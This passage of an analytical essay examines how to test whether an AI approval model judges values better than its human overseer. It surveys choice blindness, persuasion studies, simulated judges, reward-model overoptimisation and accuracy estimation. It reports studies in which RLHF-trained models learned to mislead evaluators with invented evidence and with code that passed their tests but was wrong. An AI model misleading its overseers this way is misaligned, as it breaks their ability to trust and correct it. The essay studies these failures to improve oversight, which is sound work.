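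People in the study also chose a job before they had worked in it. A closer test of later endorsement would ask them a year later whether they would take the same job again. Their answers might still favour the job they took, since people can come to prefer what they believe they have chosen. *Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) cites experiments in which researchers secretly swapped the face a person had picked for another, and the false choice influenced what the person picked afterwards.

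### Defending an answer one never gave

Psychologists use the term choice blindness for people's failure to notice that someone has replaced their choice with a different one. Hall, Johansson and Strandberg (2012), in *Lifting the Veil of Morality*, tested for it in moral opinions. They asked 160 people in a park to rate their agreement with 12 moral statements on a scale from 1 to 9. A slip of paper on the clipboard then came unstuck and exposed reversed versions of two statements. Someone who had agreed that the government should be forbidden to monitor email now appeared to have agreed that it should be permitted to. The participants were then asked to read some of the statements aloud and explain their ratings.

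Participants noticed fewer than half of the reversals, even counting those where they claimed afterwards to have felt that something was wrong. Sixty-nine per cent accepted at least one of the two reversals. Three raters who did not know the original answers read transcripts of the explanations, and all three agreed that 53 per cent of participants had argued for the opposite of their own view at least once. People who said they had strong moral opinions were no better at noticing. Even participants who had chosen 1 or 9 missed the reversal 31 per cent of the time.

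The effect can spread from single answers to a larger decision. During the 2010 Swedish election campaign, Hall, Strandberg and colleagues secretly altered people's answers to a political survey so that the totals favoured the opposing coalition (*How the Polls Can Be Both Spot On and Dead Wrong*, 2013). Participants corrected only 22 per cent of the altered answers they discussed, and 92 per cent accepted the false total as their own. Their voting intentions moved an average of 16 points towards that coalition on a 100-point scale, compared with about 2 points in a control group. The headline figure of 48 per cent who were open to switching sides is weaker evidence of the effect, because it includes 12 per cent who were undecided both before and after.

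Later studies differ on the extent of the effect. Strandberg, Sivén and colleagues (2018), in *False Beliefs and Confabulation Can Lead to Lasting Changes in Political Attitudes*, report that the changes can persist. *Depolarizing American voters* found that false feedback made people see themselves as more open to competing candidates, at least for the moment. But Rieznik, Moscovich and colleagues (2017), who used the method in Argentina, found no change in voting intentions in *A massive experiment on choice blindness in political decisions*. Their participants were also less confident in the altered answers, even when they failed to detect the alteration. A developer should therefore record the overseer's confidence along with her later verdict, since low confidence may be a sign that she does not really hold the view she is defending.

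Wu's own experiment comes closest to an overseer's work. Fifty people compared pairs of AI replies and explained their choices. On four trials each, the explanation page presented the reply they had rejected as the one they had chosen. They missed 91 per cent of the 200 swaps. The study is small, and participants could not see the two replies side by side on that page, but the page resembles an ordinary review screen that shows someone a past decision.

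The experiments show that an overseer's agreement with a verdict, and even her fluent defence of it, may result from how she was asked. They don't show that she would endorse whatever verdict she was given after months of thought, because none of these participants had much time to reconsider and some may simply have trusted the form in front of them. The developer should never tell her what she decided earlier, because if the record is wrong, she may adopt the mistaken verdict as her own.

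She may also have had no view in January. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues, 2026) argues that many people who rate AI outputs answer without holding an opinion, particularly on questions of value. Removing highly inconsistent raters from two datasets reversed the majority's view of whether a prompt was harmful in 18.6 per cent of cases. The overseer's form should therefore let her say that she has no view or finds both verdicts acceptable, and the developer should count those cases for neither side.

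The same problem would arise if a language model reviewed the verdicts in her place. Wu also told fifteen models, without pressing them, that they had preferred the reply they had rejected. Nine almost always objected when their earlier answer and reasons remained in view. But when the earlier answer gave only a choice, one model, DeepSeek-R1, accepted the false claim 51.7 per cent of the time, up from 1.5 per cent. When Wu described the models' choices correctly but pressed them to change, the typical model changed its choice about 91 per cent of the time. If the overseer's objections can change a model's verdict that easily, its agreement with her after a discussion is weak evidence that she was right.

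### Training a system to win approval

An outcome can show whether rising approval reflects real improvement. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which trains a model on human approval. The study used tasks with known answers to measure approval and correctness separately.

In one task, a language model chose between two answers to a question about a long passage and argued for its choice. Thirty-five evaluators had three minutes to decide which answer was right and could consult the passage. In the other task, ten students had ten minutes to decide whether a program was correct and could run their own tests on it. The evaluators earned more for correct decisions and did not know whether the model had produced an output before or after the training.

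| Task and source of the reward | Rise in approval (points) | Wrong outputs accepted before training | After training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, ratings of similar arguments | 6.0 | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Reading, general chatbot preferences | 9.4 | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely rose in any of the three. With the first kind of reward, evaluators' errors on the reading task rose from 42.9 to 58.5 per cent, which is worse than chance. When defending wrong answers, the trained model invented more convincing evidence and contradicted itself less often. On the programming task, it wrote tangled code that passed the evaluators' own tests. One such program passed all of those tests but only 26.8 per cent of the full set.

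Carelessness does not explain the results, since the evaluators used the full three minutes on the reading task in both conditions and spent slightly longer on the trained model's work in the programming task. When Wen and colleagues trained a model on actual correctness instead, it gave more correct answers and misled people far less often when it was wrong. The evaluators were under time pressure and the models were small by current standards, so the size of the effect may differ in other settings.

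Hiding which model wrote an output did not protect the evaluators, because they still read its arguments. An overseer in the third design also reads the model's reasons, so hiding that a machine wrote them would not protect her either. If the developer also trains the model to write reasons that win her later endorsement, her endorsement rate will probably rise whether or not the model's verdicts improve. Wen and colleagues could check correctness and see that it had not kept up with approval. For value judgments, the developer would have only the approval figures, so he should keep later endorsement out of training and use it only as a test.

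### How persuasive AI has become

Recent experiments have found that AI systems can be very persuasive even without a long campaign. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) tested 19 language models on nearly 77,000 people. Training and instructions designed to make the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate.

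Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues then compared AI systems with skilled people in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (2026). Participants rated their agreement with a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it by text for a median of 14 minutes and rated it again. Elite debaters, including four world champions, shifted ratings 8.3 points more than a conversation on another topic did, and AI systems shifted them 4.6 points more than the debaters did. Among people who had initially opposed the proposal, 48 per cent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 per cent after talking to humans, depending on the group.

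The number of checkable claims in a conversation closely predicted its effect, and the number of accurate claims predicted it less well. Participants could hardly tell when claims were false, since the share of false claims had almost no correlation (.05) with their sense that the other side had made things up. This should worry an overseer who trusts herself to spot a bad argument from the model. However, these systems were instructed to persuade, and a model asked only to explain its rating might have less effect.

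Two of the results suggest precautions for the third design. The first is to use short written reasons, which are safer than a long conversation. When the researchers limited the AI to messages of about 55 words and made it write at human speed, it did no better than debaters with extra coaching, though those debaters still moved people by 9.7 points. The second is to wait, because when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the effect of human persuaders was no longer detectable.

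The developer could therefore show the overseer the model's reasons in January and ask her for a second rating in the autumn. But a lower rating then would not show that her original change of mind was a mistake, because she could forget a sound argument as easily as a misleading one. When he asks for the second rating, he should give her the established facts again, such as the man's first message, but leave out the model's argument.

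### Arguing the other side

The developer can measure how much the overseer's endorsement depends on which argument she reads. He randomly splits the contested cases into two halves. A language model writes the strongest argument it can for the approval model's verdict in one half and for the overseer's first verdict in the other, keeping the length and style the same. She doesn't learn which verdict was hers.

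Let $m$ be the share of cases where she would accept the model's verdict whichever argument she read, $o$ the share where she would keep her own, and $f$ the share where she would follow the argument. If no argument pushes her the opposite way, the share of cases in which she accepts the model's verdict is

$$m+f \ \text{ after an argument for it, and } \ m \ \text{ after an argument against it.}$$

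Suppose these shares are 70 and 25 per cent. Then $f$ is 45 per cent, $m$ is 25 and $o$ is 30. A developer who had shown her only the model's side would report that she endorsed the model on 70 per cent of contested cases. Where the argument made no difference, she kept her own verdict slightly more often than she endorsed the model's, but with 100 cases in each half, this difference could easily be due to chance.

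A person who is persuaded by an argument is not always making a mistake, because the argument may include a decisive fact that the opposing one leaves out. Showing her both arguments together would address that omission, and if she then agrees with the model, she has at least done so after seeing the case against it.

The same precaution would help interpret studies of AI moral advice. Aharoni and colleagues (2024), in *Attributions toward artificial agents in a modified Moral Turing Test*, asked 299 American adults to rate moral evaluations written by people and by GPT-4, without telling them the source. Participants rated GPT-4's evaluations higher on almost every quality, including virtue, intelligence and trustworthiness. Dillion and colleagues (2025), in *AI language model rivals expert ethicist in perceived moral expertise*, compared GPT-4o's advice with that of the *New York Times*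 column *The Ethicist*. Americans rated the AI's advice as slightly more moral, trustworthy, thoughtful and correct.

These ratings show that the AI's advice impressed readers, but not that it was better advice, because fluent prose and a sympathetic tone can make any conclusion look more thoughtful. Aharoni's participants could later identify the computer's passages more often than chance would predict, so they were probably responding to noticeable differences in the writing. An experiment could separate the effect of the writing from that of the conclusion by having the AI and the ethicist each write up both conclusions. If readers favoured whatever the AI had written, the ratings would mostly measure its prose. Even if they favoured the AI's conclusions, whoever wrote them up, the result would show only which advice people approved of on a first reading, before they had acted on it.

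### When experience changes the judge

Waiting gives the effects of persuasion time to fade, but the overseer may change in the meantime. The philosopher L. A. Paul, in *Transformative Experience* (2014), considers experiences that teach people something they could not have learned any other way and also change what they care about. Becoming a parent can do both. In Paul's best-known example, you have the chance to become a vampire. All your friends who have done it say they love it and would never go back. But they are vampires now, and you can't tell whether their enthusiasm is a reason for you to become one.

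Suppose the overseer's own father dies in April, and in June she rates the blunt reply 8. Losing him may have taught her how a grieving person hears bluntness, in which case her June rating is better informed. Or it may have made her value candour more, and then the 8 does not correct a mistake in her earlier 3. Both changes could happen at once, and we can't tell from the rating alone which occurred.

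One possible reason to trust the later verdict comes from John Stuart Mill, who proposed comparing two pleasures by asking people who have experienced both. In June the overseer has known life before and after a bereavement, whereas in January she had known only life before it. This argument works only if she still understands the outlook she gave up. The developer could test that by asking her in June to predict how she rated a set of replies in January, after she has forgotten those ratings, and comparing her predictions with them.

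People's later verdicts sometimes adjust to the options they had. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) discusses the fable of the fox who cannot reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Philosophers call desires that adjust in this way adaptive preferences, and worry especially about people who accept deprivation because they have never had a real alternative. An overseer whose objections never changed the system might stop objecting to blunt replies for a similar reason. The developer could tell her, truthfully, that the policy is open again and that her answer will decide it. If she then objects, her earlier acceptance was probably resignation.

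Even a reasonable endorsement may not show that the decision behind it was right. In *"I'll Be Glad I Did It" Reasoning and the Significance of Future Desires* (2009), Elizabeth Harman discusses Derek Parfit's case of a teenage girl deciding whether to have a child now. If she does, she will love the child and be glad she had it. Her gladness would be entirely reasonable, but it doesn't show that she should have a child now, because it depends on an attachment that her decision created. Likewise, an overseer who has spent a year building a service around blunt advice may be attached to it, and her endorsement would be poor evidence that she was wrong to object at the start.

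The model can also change the values of the person who later endorses it. If she works with it for a year and sees its rating of every reply, she may drift towards its standards and then approve of its old ratings. The developer can check for this by hiding the model's ratings from her for some kinds of case, chosen at random. If her judgments move towards the model's only on the kinds where she saw its ratings, the model has probably influenced her.

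### Several routes to the same verdict

These difficulties are most serious for a single later verdict. If the overseer reaches the same conclusion after reading the arguments in either order, after studying the facts alone, and after talking to bereaved people, it is harder to attribute that conclusion to any one of those influences. Someone who thinks reflection merely produces values can still object that every route started from the same person. But for deciding whose verdict to use, a conclusion reached in all three ways is better supported than one that depends on which came last.

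How much better depends on whether the routes could go wrong in different ways. Assume there is a right answer and that each route finds it 70 per cent of the time. If the errors are independent, three routes that agree are right with probability

$$\frac{0.7^3}{0.7^3+0.3^3}\approx 0.93$$

Now suppose that a prejudice misleads her in 20 per cent of cases, whichever route she takes, and that in the rest each route is right 87.5 per cent of the time. Each route is still right 70 per cent of the time overall, but when all three agree, they are right only about 73 per cent of the time. Sending her back to think alone three times would therefore add little if she brought the same prejudice each time.

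A developer could run the test in this way:

1. Before the test, he asks the overseer which influences she would count as learning. She might accept meeting bereaved people and refuse flattery or a bonus for agreeing with the model.
2. He chooses routes that she accepts and that differ in the order of the arguments, the source of the facts and the people she talks to.
3. She judges each contested case afresh after one route, and again after another route some months later. The developer varies the order of the routes at random.
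4. She also repeats some cases by the same route. If she reverses herself on these as often as she does between routes, the reversals are probably random error, and the route itself makes little difference.
5. At the end, he describes the whole process to her and asks whether she still considers it fair.

The developer then counts only the cases where her verdict was the same every time, and reports how many he left out. Suppose 90 of the 200 contested cases qualify, and she sides with the model on 50 of them and with her first verdict on 40. The model's share is 56 per cent, with a standard error of about 5 points, so the test has not shown whether the model or her first verdict is better. He can't use the other 110 cases because she has no settled endorsement on them.

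## Experiments in which the right values are known by design

An experimenter can avoid the problem of unsettled verdicts by deciding what the right values are before anyone judges a case. For example, he might decide that honesty counts twice as much as kindness, have people or a computer program judge replies by that rule with some error, and then fit a model to the judgments. Since he knows the rule, he can check whether the model follows it more closely than the judgments did. Values fixed this way are a planted criterion. With one, he can compare judge and model as Goldberg did with psychiatric diagnoses, and nobody can dispute the right answers.

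### Teaching people a rule

An early example is Yntema and Torgerson's 1961 experiment with sizes, shapes and colours. A weighted sum fitted to a person's judgments did better than that person.

John and Edwards (1978), in *Subjective Versus Statistical Importance Weights*, taught simpler rules to 17 undergraduates. In their first experiment, nine students learned to price imaginary diamonds. A screen showed a diamond's ratings for cut, colour, clarity and carats, each from 0 to 10. The student typed a price, and the computer then showed the true price and the size of the error. Each student priced 100 diamonds. Nobody told them the rule, which was

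$$\text{price} = 200\,\text{cut} + 50\,\text{colour} + 100\,\text{clarity} + 400\,\text{carat} + 500 + e$$

where $e$ is a random error with a standard deviation of 300. A diamond with ratings of 8.6, 5.4, 8.9 and 2.1 is worth 1,720 + 270 + 890 + 840 + 500 = 4,220 before the random error.

John and Edwards fitted a regression to each student's estimates. Its output had a typical correlation of .97 with the best weighted sum for predicting the true prices. The students' own estimates had a typical correlation of .76 with the true prices in the second half of the training. These two figures are not directly comparable, because the true prices include the random error and the weighted sum does not. The table gives comparable figures. Those marked "about" are calculated from the published medians, using the correlation between the best weighted sum and the true prices, which was also .97.

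| | Correlation with true prices | Correlation with best weighted sum |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | .73 | .76 |
| Student's estimates | .76 | about .78 |
| Carats alone | .84 | .86 |
| Weights the student stated | about .91 | .94 |
| Model of the student | about .94 | .97 |

The typical student would have done better by looking only at the carats, but a model of that student did much better than carats alone. The students had learned roughly the right weights but applied them inconsistently. Equal weights beat the models of the judges in Dawes's studies but did badly here, probably because the rule gives carats eight times the weight of colour. The closer to equal an experimenter makes the weights, the more dispensable the judge's policy looks.

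The design also prevented the students from beating their models through insight. The price depended only on the four ratings and an unpredictable error, so a student's departures from the formula could be right only by luck (in the lens model's terms, $C$ had to be close to zero). With an overseer's approval, the main dispute is whether such departures are insights. A fairer experiment would let the students see something that affects the price but isn't in the regression, such as a crack in the stone. The experimenter could then vary how much the crack matters and find out when the students start to beat their models.

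Three of the nine students also misreported their own weights. They ranked cut as the most important feature, but their price estimates didn't follow that ranking. John and Edwards suggest that they may have been repeating something they knew about real diamonds. Anyone who tries to plant moral values will have more trouble of this kind, because people already have much stronger views about honesty than about a diamond's clarity.

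### When the features go together

Neal Schmitt published a similar experiment in the same year. According to John and Edwards's review of weighting methods, his participants learned to predict students' grades from three or four scores, including verbal ability and past achievement. Schmitt then obtained each participant's weights by regression on their predictions and by three methods in which participants stated the weights themselves. All four sets of weights matched the taught rule equally well.

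But almost any weights would have matched it, because two pairs of Schmitt's four scores correlated .78. If two features correlate that highly, a formula that weights them equally correlates .94 with a formula that uses only one of them. If the features are unrelated, the correlation is only .71. The participants' stated weights were nearly equal, while the supposedly correct weights were .63, −.15, .16 and .40. A test of an approval model would have the same flaw if honest replies were nearly always kind.

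John and Edwards avoided this in their first experiment by making the four ratings independent. In their second, they gave eight more students correlated ratings. Four saw diamonds in which good colour usually came with good clarity (a correlation of .86). All four improved, and the models fitted to their estimates matched the taught rule almost perfectly. The other four saw diamonds in which good colour nearly always came with poor clarity, and good cut usually came with few carats. Two of these students never learned the rule well. One student's estimates correlated .39 with the true prices over the first fifty diamonds and only .06 over the next fifty. John and Edwards attribute the difference between the groups to the correlations, though the two groups also learned different weights.

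Conflicts between features are common in real choices. If one option is better in every respect, nobody needs to know the weights. John and Edwards cite a proof by McClelland that once such options are set aside, the features of the remaining options tend to be negatively correlated. The weights therefore matter most in the kind of case the students found hardest to learn.

Correlated features can even make it unclear what the planted answer is. In one rule, each extra point of clarity added 20 to the price, but an ordinary regression on the 100 prices gave clarity a negative weight because clarity was hard to separate from colour. John and Edwards scored the students against weights estimated from the prices by both this regression and a more stable method. This is defensible because a student can learn only what can be inferred from the prices, but a student who had guessed the actual rule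 would have lost marks under the ordinary regression.

An experimenter can also tell people the values. In 1976, Brehmer and Qvarnström gave people the ratio of the weights on two features and then asked for judgments. The slopes of a regression on the judgments corresponded to that ratio. This explained why some earlier researchers had concluded that people misdescribe their own policies. They had measured a feature's importance by its share of the variance in a person's judgments. A feature with twice the weight of another accounts for four times as much variance if the two vary equally and independently, so people who said "twice" seemed wrong even though they had described the slopes correctly. A developer could make the same mistake with an approval model, and can check for it by asking the overseer to follow a known rule for an afternoon.

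### Planting values in simulated judges

A computer program can act as the judge instead. It learns the rule perfectly, has no opinions of its own and can produce millions of judgments. But the experimenter has to specify how the program makes mistakes, and this choice can determine the result.

Suppose a program rates replies for honesty, kindness and quality of English, which vary independently and by the same amount. The planted value of each reply is twice its honesty plus its kindness. The next table shows how well the program's ratings and a model of those ratings correlate with the planted values, assuming enough data to fit the model perfectly.

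| How the program departs from honesty and kindness | Ratings | Model |
|---|---|---|
| Random error only | .75 | 1.00 |
| A steady penalty for poor English, planted as a mistake | .75 | .75 |
| Both | .62 | .75 |
| The same steady penalty, planted as one of the values | 1.00 | 1.00 |

The random error has a variance of 4, and the penalty is 2 points for each standard deviation of English quality. The model removes all the random error and none of the penalty. The second and fourth programs produce identical ratings and differ only in what the experimenter wrote down as the right answer. A simulation can therefore show what a model would do with a given kind of error, but the experimenter needs other evidence to learn which errors a real overseer makes.

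### A simulated population that allocates aid

Nowak (2026), in *AllotNet*, used simulated judges on a very large scale. AllotNet is a model of how people decide who should get scarce humanitarian aid first. Nowak intends to fit it to the answers of real volunteers, but points out that nobody could then check whether the model had inferred their values correctly. He therefore tested it first on a simulated population whose values he had set. *AllotNet* is a single-author preprint, and Nowak declares that he wants to train an aid-allocation system on the eventual data.

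Each simulated participant belongs to one of eight moral types and scores every option as a weighted sum of seven ethical criteria. Some participants also favour people like themselves. The program adds random error and usually picks the option with the highest total, but it may reject all the options, split the budget or skip the question. Five regional groups contain the eight types in different proportions. The program produced 5.6 million sessions and about 98 million usable choices, and Nowak kept the planted values out of the training.

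AllotNet consists mainly of eight weighted sums. A small neural network uses a participant's context, such as language, country and speed of answering, to estimate how much each sum applies to that participant. After training, AllotNet ranked the seven criteria in the planted order. It sorted participants into types with a score of .67 on an index where 1 is perfect and 0 is chance. It also attributed the planted favouritism mainly to one of the eight sums.

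However, AllotNet predicted only 71 per cent of individual choices. Nowak explains that the participants choose partly at random, so a model that predicted them much better would be fitting noise. A model can therefore predict held-out choices only modestly well and still recover the values behind them almost perfectly, at least with this much data.

AllotNet passed all sixteen checks that Nowak had set before training, but only eight were separate tests of the moral part of the model and the simulated sessions. Seven others tested the parts that predict the effects of aid and plan a budget, and the sixteenth repeated the first eight on a later version. Two of the first eight were weaker than their titles suggested. According to its title, one tested whether the model recovered values better from one group of sessions than from another, but it allowed the first group to be slightly worse,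 and the two hardly differed. The other concerned the share of sessions that participants completed. The result missed the intended range and passed only because the check allowed a wider one. Nowak reports both weaknesses.

AllotNet's budget plans achieved 99.4 per cent of the benefit that the same planning method achieved with the simulation's true effects. That would mean little if every plan did about equally well, so before training he had run a control to check that good planning made a difference in the simulation. Planning with the true effects achieved 1.39 times the benefit of giving every household in need the same amount of cash. A test of an approval model needs a similar control, because a high score is uninformative if a model with arbitrary weights would also get one.

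The main limitation is that the simulation and the model have the same structure. Both use weighted sums of seven criteria, and both have eight types. Nowak lists this first among his limitations and says the checks show nothing about preferences that are not linear in the criteria. Yntema and Torgerson set a harder test in this respect, because the fitted model could not express their rule. Nowak also warns that a method that recovers strong planted differences may not find the weaker differences a real population might have.

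No one has trained AllotNet on real data either. Only 12 people had answered any of its dilemmas before launch, and Nowak excluded their 206 responses as test traffic. He expects the real study to yield several thousand comparisons in each part of the sample, far too few for the full model, and has registered a simpler statistical model as a competitor. Outsiders can't yet check the recovered values, because Nowak is withholding the names of the criteria and the planted weights until August 2030 so that future participants won't learn how their answers are scored.

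AllotNet has an operating mode that sets the weight on a participant's own group to zero. Nowak argues sensibly that a model should be shown to detect a bias before anyone trusts it to remove one. His simulation assumes that favouritism is a bias, because he planted it as one. But a real participant who puts her own community first may think she owes it more, and we can't tell from her choices alone whether this is a mistake or a value.

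### A reward model as the final authority

In these experiments, AI researchers often use one reward model, called the gold reward model, to define what is right in place of a human overseer. It compares pairs of replies, and the researchers train a second reward model, the proxy, on those comparisons. They then train a system to give replies that the proxy scores highly, or select such replies from its output, and use the gold model to measure whether the replies are actually improving. With a human overseer, this last step would require many new ratings.

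Gao, Schulman and Hilton introduced the design in 2022. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, summarise what they found. As the system moved away from its original behaviour to please the proxy, the gold score first rose, roughly in proportion to the square root of the distance. Beyond a certain distance it stalled or fell, while the researchers were still pushing the proxy's score upwards. (The distance is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the probabilities of different replies have changed.)

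The fall means that the proxy's errors are worse among the replies it rates most highly, or among new kinds of reply that the system has learned to produce. Ordinary random error would not explain it. If the proxy and gold scores were jointly normal with a correlation of .9, replies that the proxy puts 3 standard deviations above average would average 2.7 standard deviations above on the gold scale, and replies at 5 would average 4.5. Stronger selection would then always raise the gold score, though by less than the proxy score.

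This limits what a developer can conclude from the rule that a model beats a single rating if its held-out fit exceeds the overseer's retest reliability. He measures both on one set of replies. Once he trains a system against the model, the system's replies become less like that set, and the model may no longer beat a single rating. He can check by stopping the training at several points, having the overseer rate fresh replies twice at each point, and recalculating both measures.

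Aouad and colleagues asked how far a system can safely move, given the amount of data behind the proxy. Their gold model has 70 billion parameters, and their proxies have between 0.6 and 4 billion. They took 1,000 prompts from a public collection, generated 600 replies to each and paired them up, which gave at most 300,000 comparisons. They also proved a limit on the improvement in a simplified version of the problem:

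$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $\sigma$ is the standard deviation of the gold scores, $K$ is the distance the system has moved, $M$ is the number of comparisons and $p$ is the share of all possible replies that suit a given prompt. The logarithm appears because $M$ comparisons can involve at most $2M$ different replies. A system with no information about any other reply can at best pick the highest-scoring of those, and the maximum of many random draws grows very slowly with the number of draws.

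If $p$ is 1, which allows the largest gain, 3,000 comparisons limit the gain to about 4.2 standard deviations and 300,000 limit it to about 5.2. A hundred times as much data raises the limit by only about a quarter. A formula of the same general shape accounted for 97 to 99 per cent of the variation in the experiments. The proof assumes that knowing the quality of one reply doesn't help predict the quality of a similar one. Real reward models depend on such similarities, so the formula's good fit is more persuasive than the proof.

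In the basic version of these experiments, the proxy could never beat the judge. The gold model supplied both the training labels and the right answers, so the best possible proxy would only have equalled it. Aouad and colleagues also tested noisy labels, which resemble the verdicts of a tired overseer. The probability that the noisy judge prefers reply $i$ to reply $j$ is

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-(R_i-R_j)/\beta}}$$

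where $R_i$ and $R_j$ are the gold scores and $\beta$ sets the amount of noise. If the difference between the scores equals $\beta$, the judge picks the better reply 73 per cent of the time.

A model can do better than that by combining many comparisons. In one of the proofs, the noisy judge compares every pair in a fixed set of replies, and each reply's score is the percentage of its comparisons that it wins. With 300,000 comparisons, the set could contain 774 replies, each compared with the other 773. The error in a reply's score would be less than 2 percentage points, even though the judge is often wrong about individual pairs. This is an idealised form of Dawes's original explanation of bootstrapping, and it works because the noise depends only on how close two replies are in quality.

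The gold model itself is not a source of good values. Researchers use it because it answers consistently at any hour.

### Overseers who know less than the people who check them

The gold model in those experiments was far larger than the proxies. Developers often worry more about the opposite situation, in which the overseer understands less than the system. They can study it now by choosing an overseer who knows less than available experts. Researchers call this sandwiching, because the system's ability lies between the overseer's and the experts'.

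For example, a first-year medical student could rate an assistant's advice about end-of-life care, and a developer could train an approval model on her ratings alone. Experienced clinicians would then judge a separate set of replies without seeing either her verdicts or the model's. To interpret the result, the developer also needs a second model that he has trained on clinicians' ratings. Suppose the student agrees with the clinicians on 70 per cent of the replies, the model of the student on 76 per cent and the model of the clinicians on 88 per cent. The model of the student has then closed a third of the gap:

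$$\frac{76-70}{88-70}=\frac{1}{3}$$

Without the second model, the developer could not tell whether 76 per cent was disappointing or close to the best any model could do.

Wen and colleagues ran a related test in their study of misleading language models. They used hurried evaluators instead of the student and known right answers instead of the clinicians' verdicts.

But the clinicians may be better informed than the student without having better values. A developer can avoid this by having the same person act as both overseer and checker. He hides something from her, such as the message in which the grieving man asked for a blunt answer, and trains the approval model on the ratings she gives without it. Later he shows her the whole conversation, asks her to rate it again, and scores both her first ratings and the model against the new ones. This way, the standard reflects her own values,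 and the developer controls only what she knows. He should also have her rate some conversations again with no new information, so that he can subtract ordinary changes of mind.

The method covers only mistakes that somebody can correct. Clinicians can see a student's errors, but the overseer of a system that surpasses every expert might make errors that nobody can see. Predicting the overseer's errors from the student's is an extrapolation, much like Goldberg's from psychiatric patients to callers at a suicide prevention centre. It is more secure if the result holds as the gap in expertise widens, for example when people with no medical training take the place of final-year students.

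### How much a success or failure proves

Recovering the known values shows that a method works if real judgments arise in the way the experiment assumes. A developer usually learns more from a failure, because a method that cannot recover values under favourable conditions is unlikely to do so with a real overseer. Suppose a developer thinks his method has an even chance of working on real judgments. A method that would work has a 95 per cent chance of passing a simulation, but one that would not still has an 80 per cent chance, because the simulation suits it. A pass should then raise his estimate only from 50 to 54 per cent, while a failure should lower it to 20 per cent.

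A failure with human judges is harder to interpret than one with simulated judges. John and Edwards got poor weights from the students who saw conflicting features, partly because those students had not learned the rule. A simulated judge follows the planted rule by construction, so a failure suggests a problem with the method or the amount of data. It can also mean that the experimenter made the simulation harder than reality, for example by adding more random error than real overseers show when they rate the same cases twice.

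Passing a simulation is stronger evidence that a method works if the simulation is demanding but realistic. If a method that would fail on real judgments had only a 30 per cent chance of passing, a pass would raise the developer's estimate that his method works to 76 per cent. He can make the simulation more demanding by planting rules that his model cannot express exactly, such as "candour is good except in grief", and by including mistakes that depend on the features of a case. He can use a real overseer's repeated ratings to decide how much random error to add. Someone else should choose the planted values and keep them secret until he has submitted his estimates. In some trials that person should plant no favouritism, to test whether the model's estimates show some anyway.

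## Estimating accuracy from several imperfect standards

With a real overseer, the developer has to rely on standards such as a panel's verdicts or the overseer's own later verdicts, and these contain mistakes too. The mistakes can hide part of a real difference between the model and the overseer, or make the worse of the two look better. With several standards, the developer can estimate each one's accuracy from how often they agree, but he has to assume something about which mistakes they share.

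### How a panel's mistakes change the result

Suppose the overseer, her approval model and a panel each approve or reject the same replies. Assume every reply has a right verdict, such as the one the overseer would give if she knew all the relevant facts. The model is right about 90 per cent of replies, the overseer about 80 per cent and the panel about 85 per cent. Their errors are independent, and each judge is as likely to approve a bad reply as to reject a good one.

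The model agrees with the panel when both are right or both are wrong:

$$(0.90\times0.85)+(0.10\times0.15)=0.78$$

The same calculation gives .71 for the overseer. The model is 10 points more accurate than the overseer but appears only 7 points more accurate. In general, scoring against a panel with accuracy $p$ multiplies the true gap by $2p-1$, which is .7 here. A panel that was right only 60 per cent of the time would shrink the gap to 2 points. The better judge still scores higher on average, so the developer can make up for the smaller gap by collecting more cases.

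More cases don't help if the panel shares the overseer's mistakes. Suppose its members come from her profession and share her excessive dislike of blunt replies. The panel is still wrong on 15 per cent of replies, but the overseer is now wrong on most of the same ones, which make up 12 per cent of all replies. They disagree only on the 3 per cent where the panel alone is wrong and the 8 per cent where she alone is wrong, so they agree on 89 per cent. The model still agrees with the panel on 78 per cent. The developer would conclude that the overseer is 11 points more accurate than the model, when she is 10 points less accurate.

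A smaller overlap in errors would still mislead him. If the overseer's and the panel's errors were independent, both would be wrong on 3 per cent of replies. The overseer and the model would look equally good if that figure rose to 6.5 per cent.

### Estimating accuracy from agreement alone

Latent-class models can estimate accuracy when every standard is imperfect. They treat the right verdict as unobserved and infer each judge's accuracy from the pattern of verdicts. Dawid and Skene (1979) developed such a method for observers with unknown error rates in *Maximum Likelihood Estimation of Observer Error-Rates Using the EM Algorithm*. Hui and Walter (1980) showed how to estimate the error rates of two medical tests by giving both tests to two populations with different rates of disease.

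The simplest case has three judges with independent errors that are equally likely for either answer. If $a_i$ is the accuracy of judge $i$, and $A_{ij}$ is how often judges $i$ and $j$ agree, then

$$(2a_i-1)(2a_j-1)=2A_{ij}-1$$

The three pairs of judges give three equations for the three unknown accuracies. In the example with independent errors, the model agrees with the overseer on .74 of replies and with the panel on .78, and the overseer agrees with the panel on .71. Multiplying the model's two equations and dividing by the third gives

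$$(2a_{\text{model}}-1)^2=\frac{0.48\times0.56}{0.42}=0.64$$

so $2a_{\text{model}}-1$ is .8 and the model's accuracy is 90 per cent. The same steps give 80 per cent for the overseer and 85 per cent for the panel. The developer has recovered all three accuracies without knowing the right verdict on any reply.

The square root could also be −.8, which would make the model right 10 per cent of the time, the overseer 20 per cent and the panel 15 per cent. Those figures fit the verdicts equally well, so the developer has to assume that the judges are usually right, much as he had to rule out the anti-rational reading in Armstrong and Mindermann's proof.

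Judges often make one kind of error more than another, and some may not see every case. Dawid and Skene's algorithm allows for this:

1. Start with a guess at the right verdict on each case, such as the majority's.
2. Score each judge against the guesses to estimate how often the judge makes each kind of error.
3. Use those error rates to recalculate the probability of each verdict being right, giving more weight to more accurate judges.
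4. Repeat the last two steps until the numbers stop changing.

This method fails if two judges share errors and the developer assumes they don't. With agreements of .74, .78 and .89, the formula gives the model an accuracy of about 79 per cent, the overseer 91 per cent and the panel 98 per cent. The true figures are still 90, 80 and 85. The errors that the panel shares with the overseer raise the agreement between them, and the formula counts that agreement as evidence that both are accurate.

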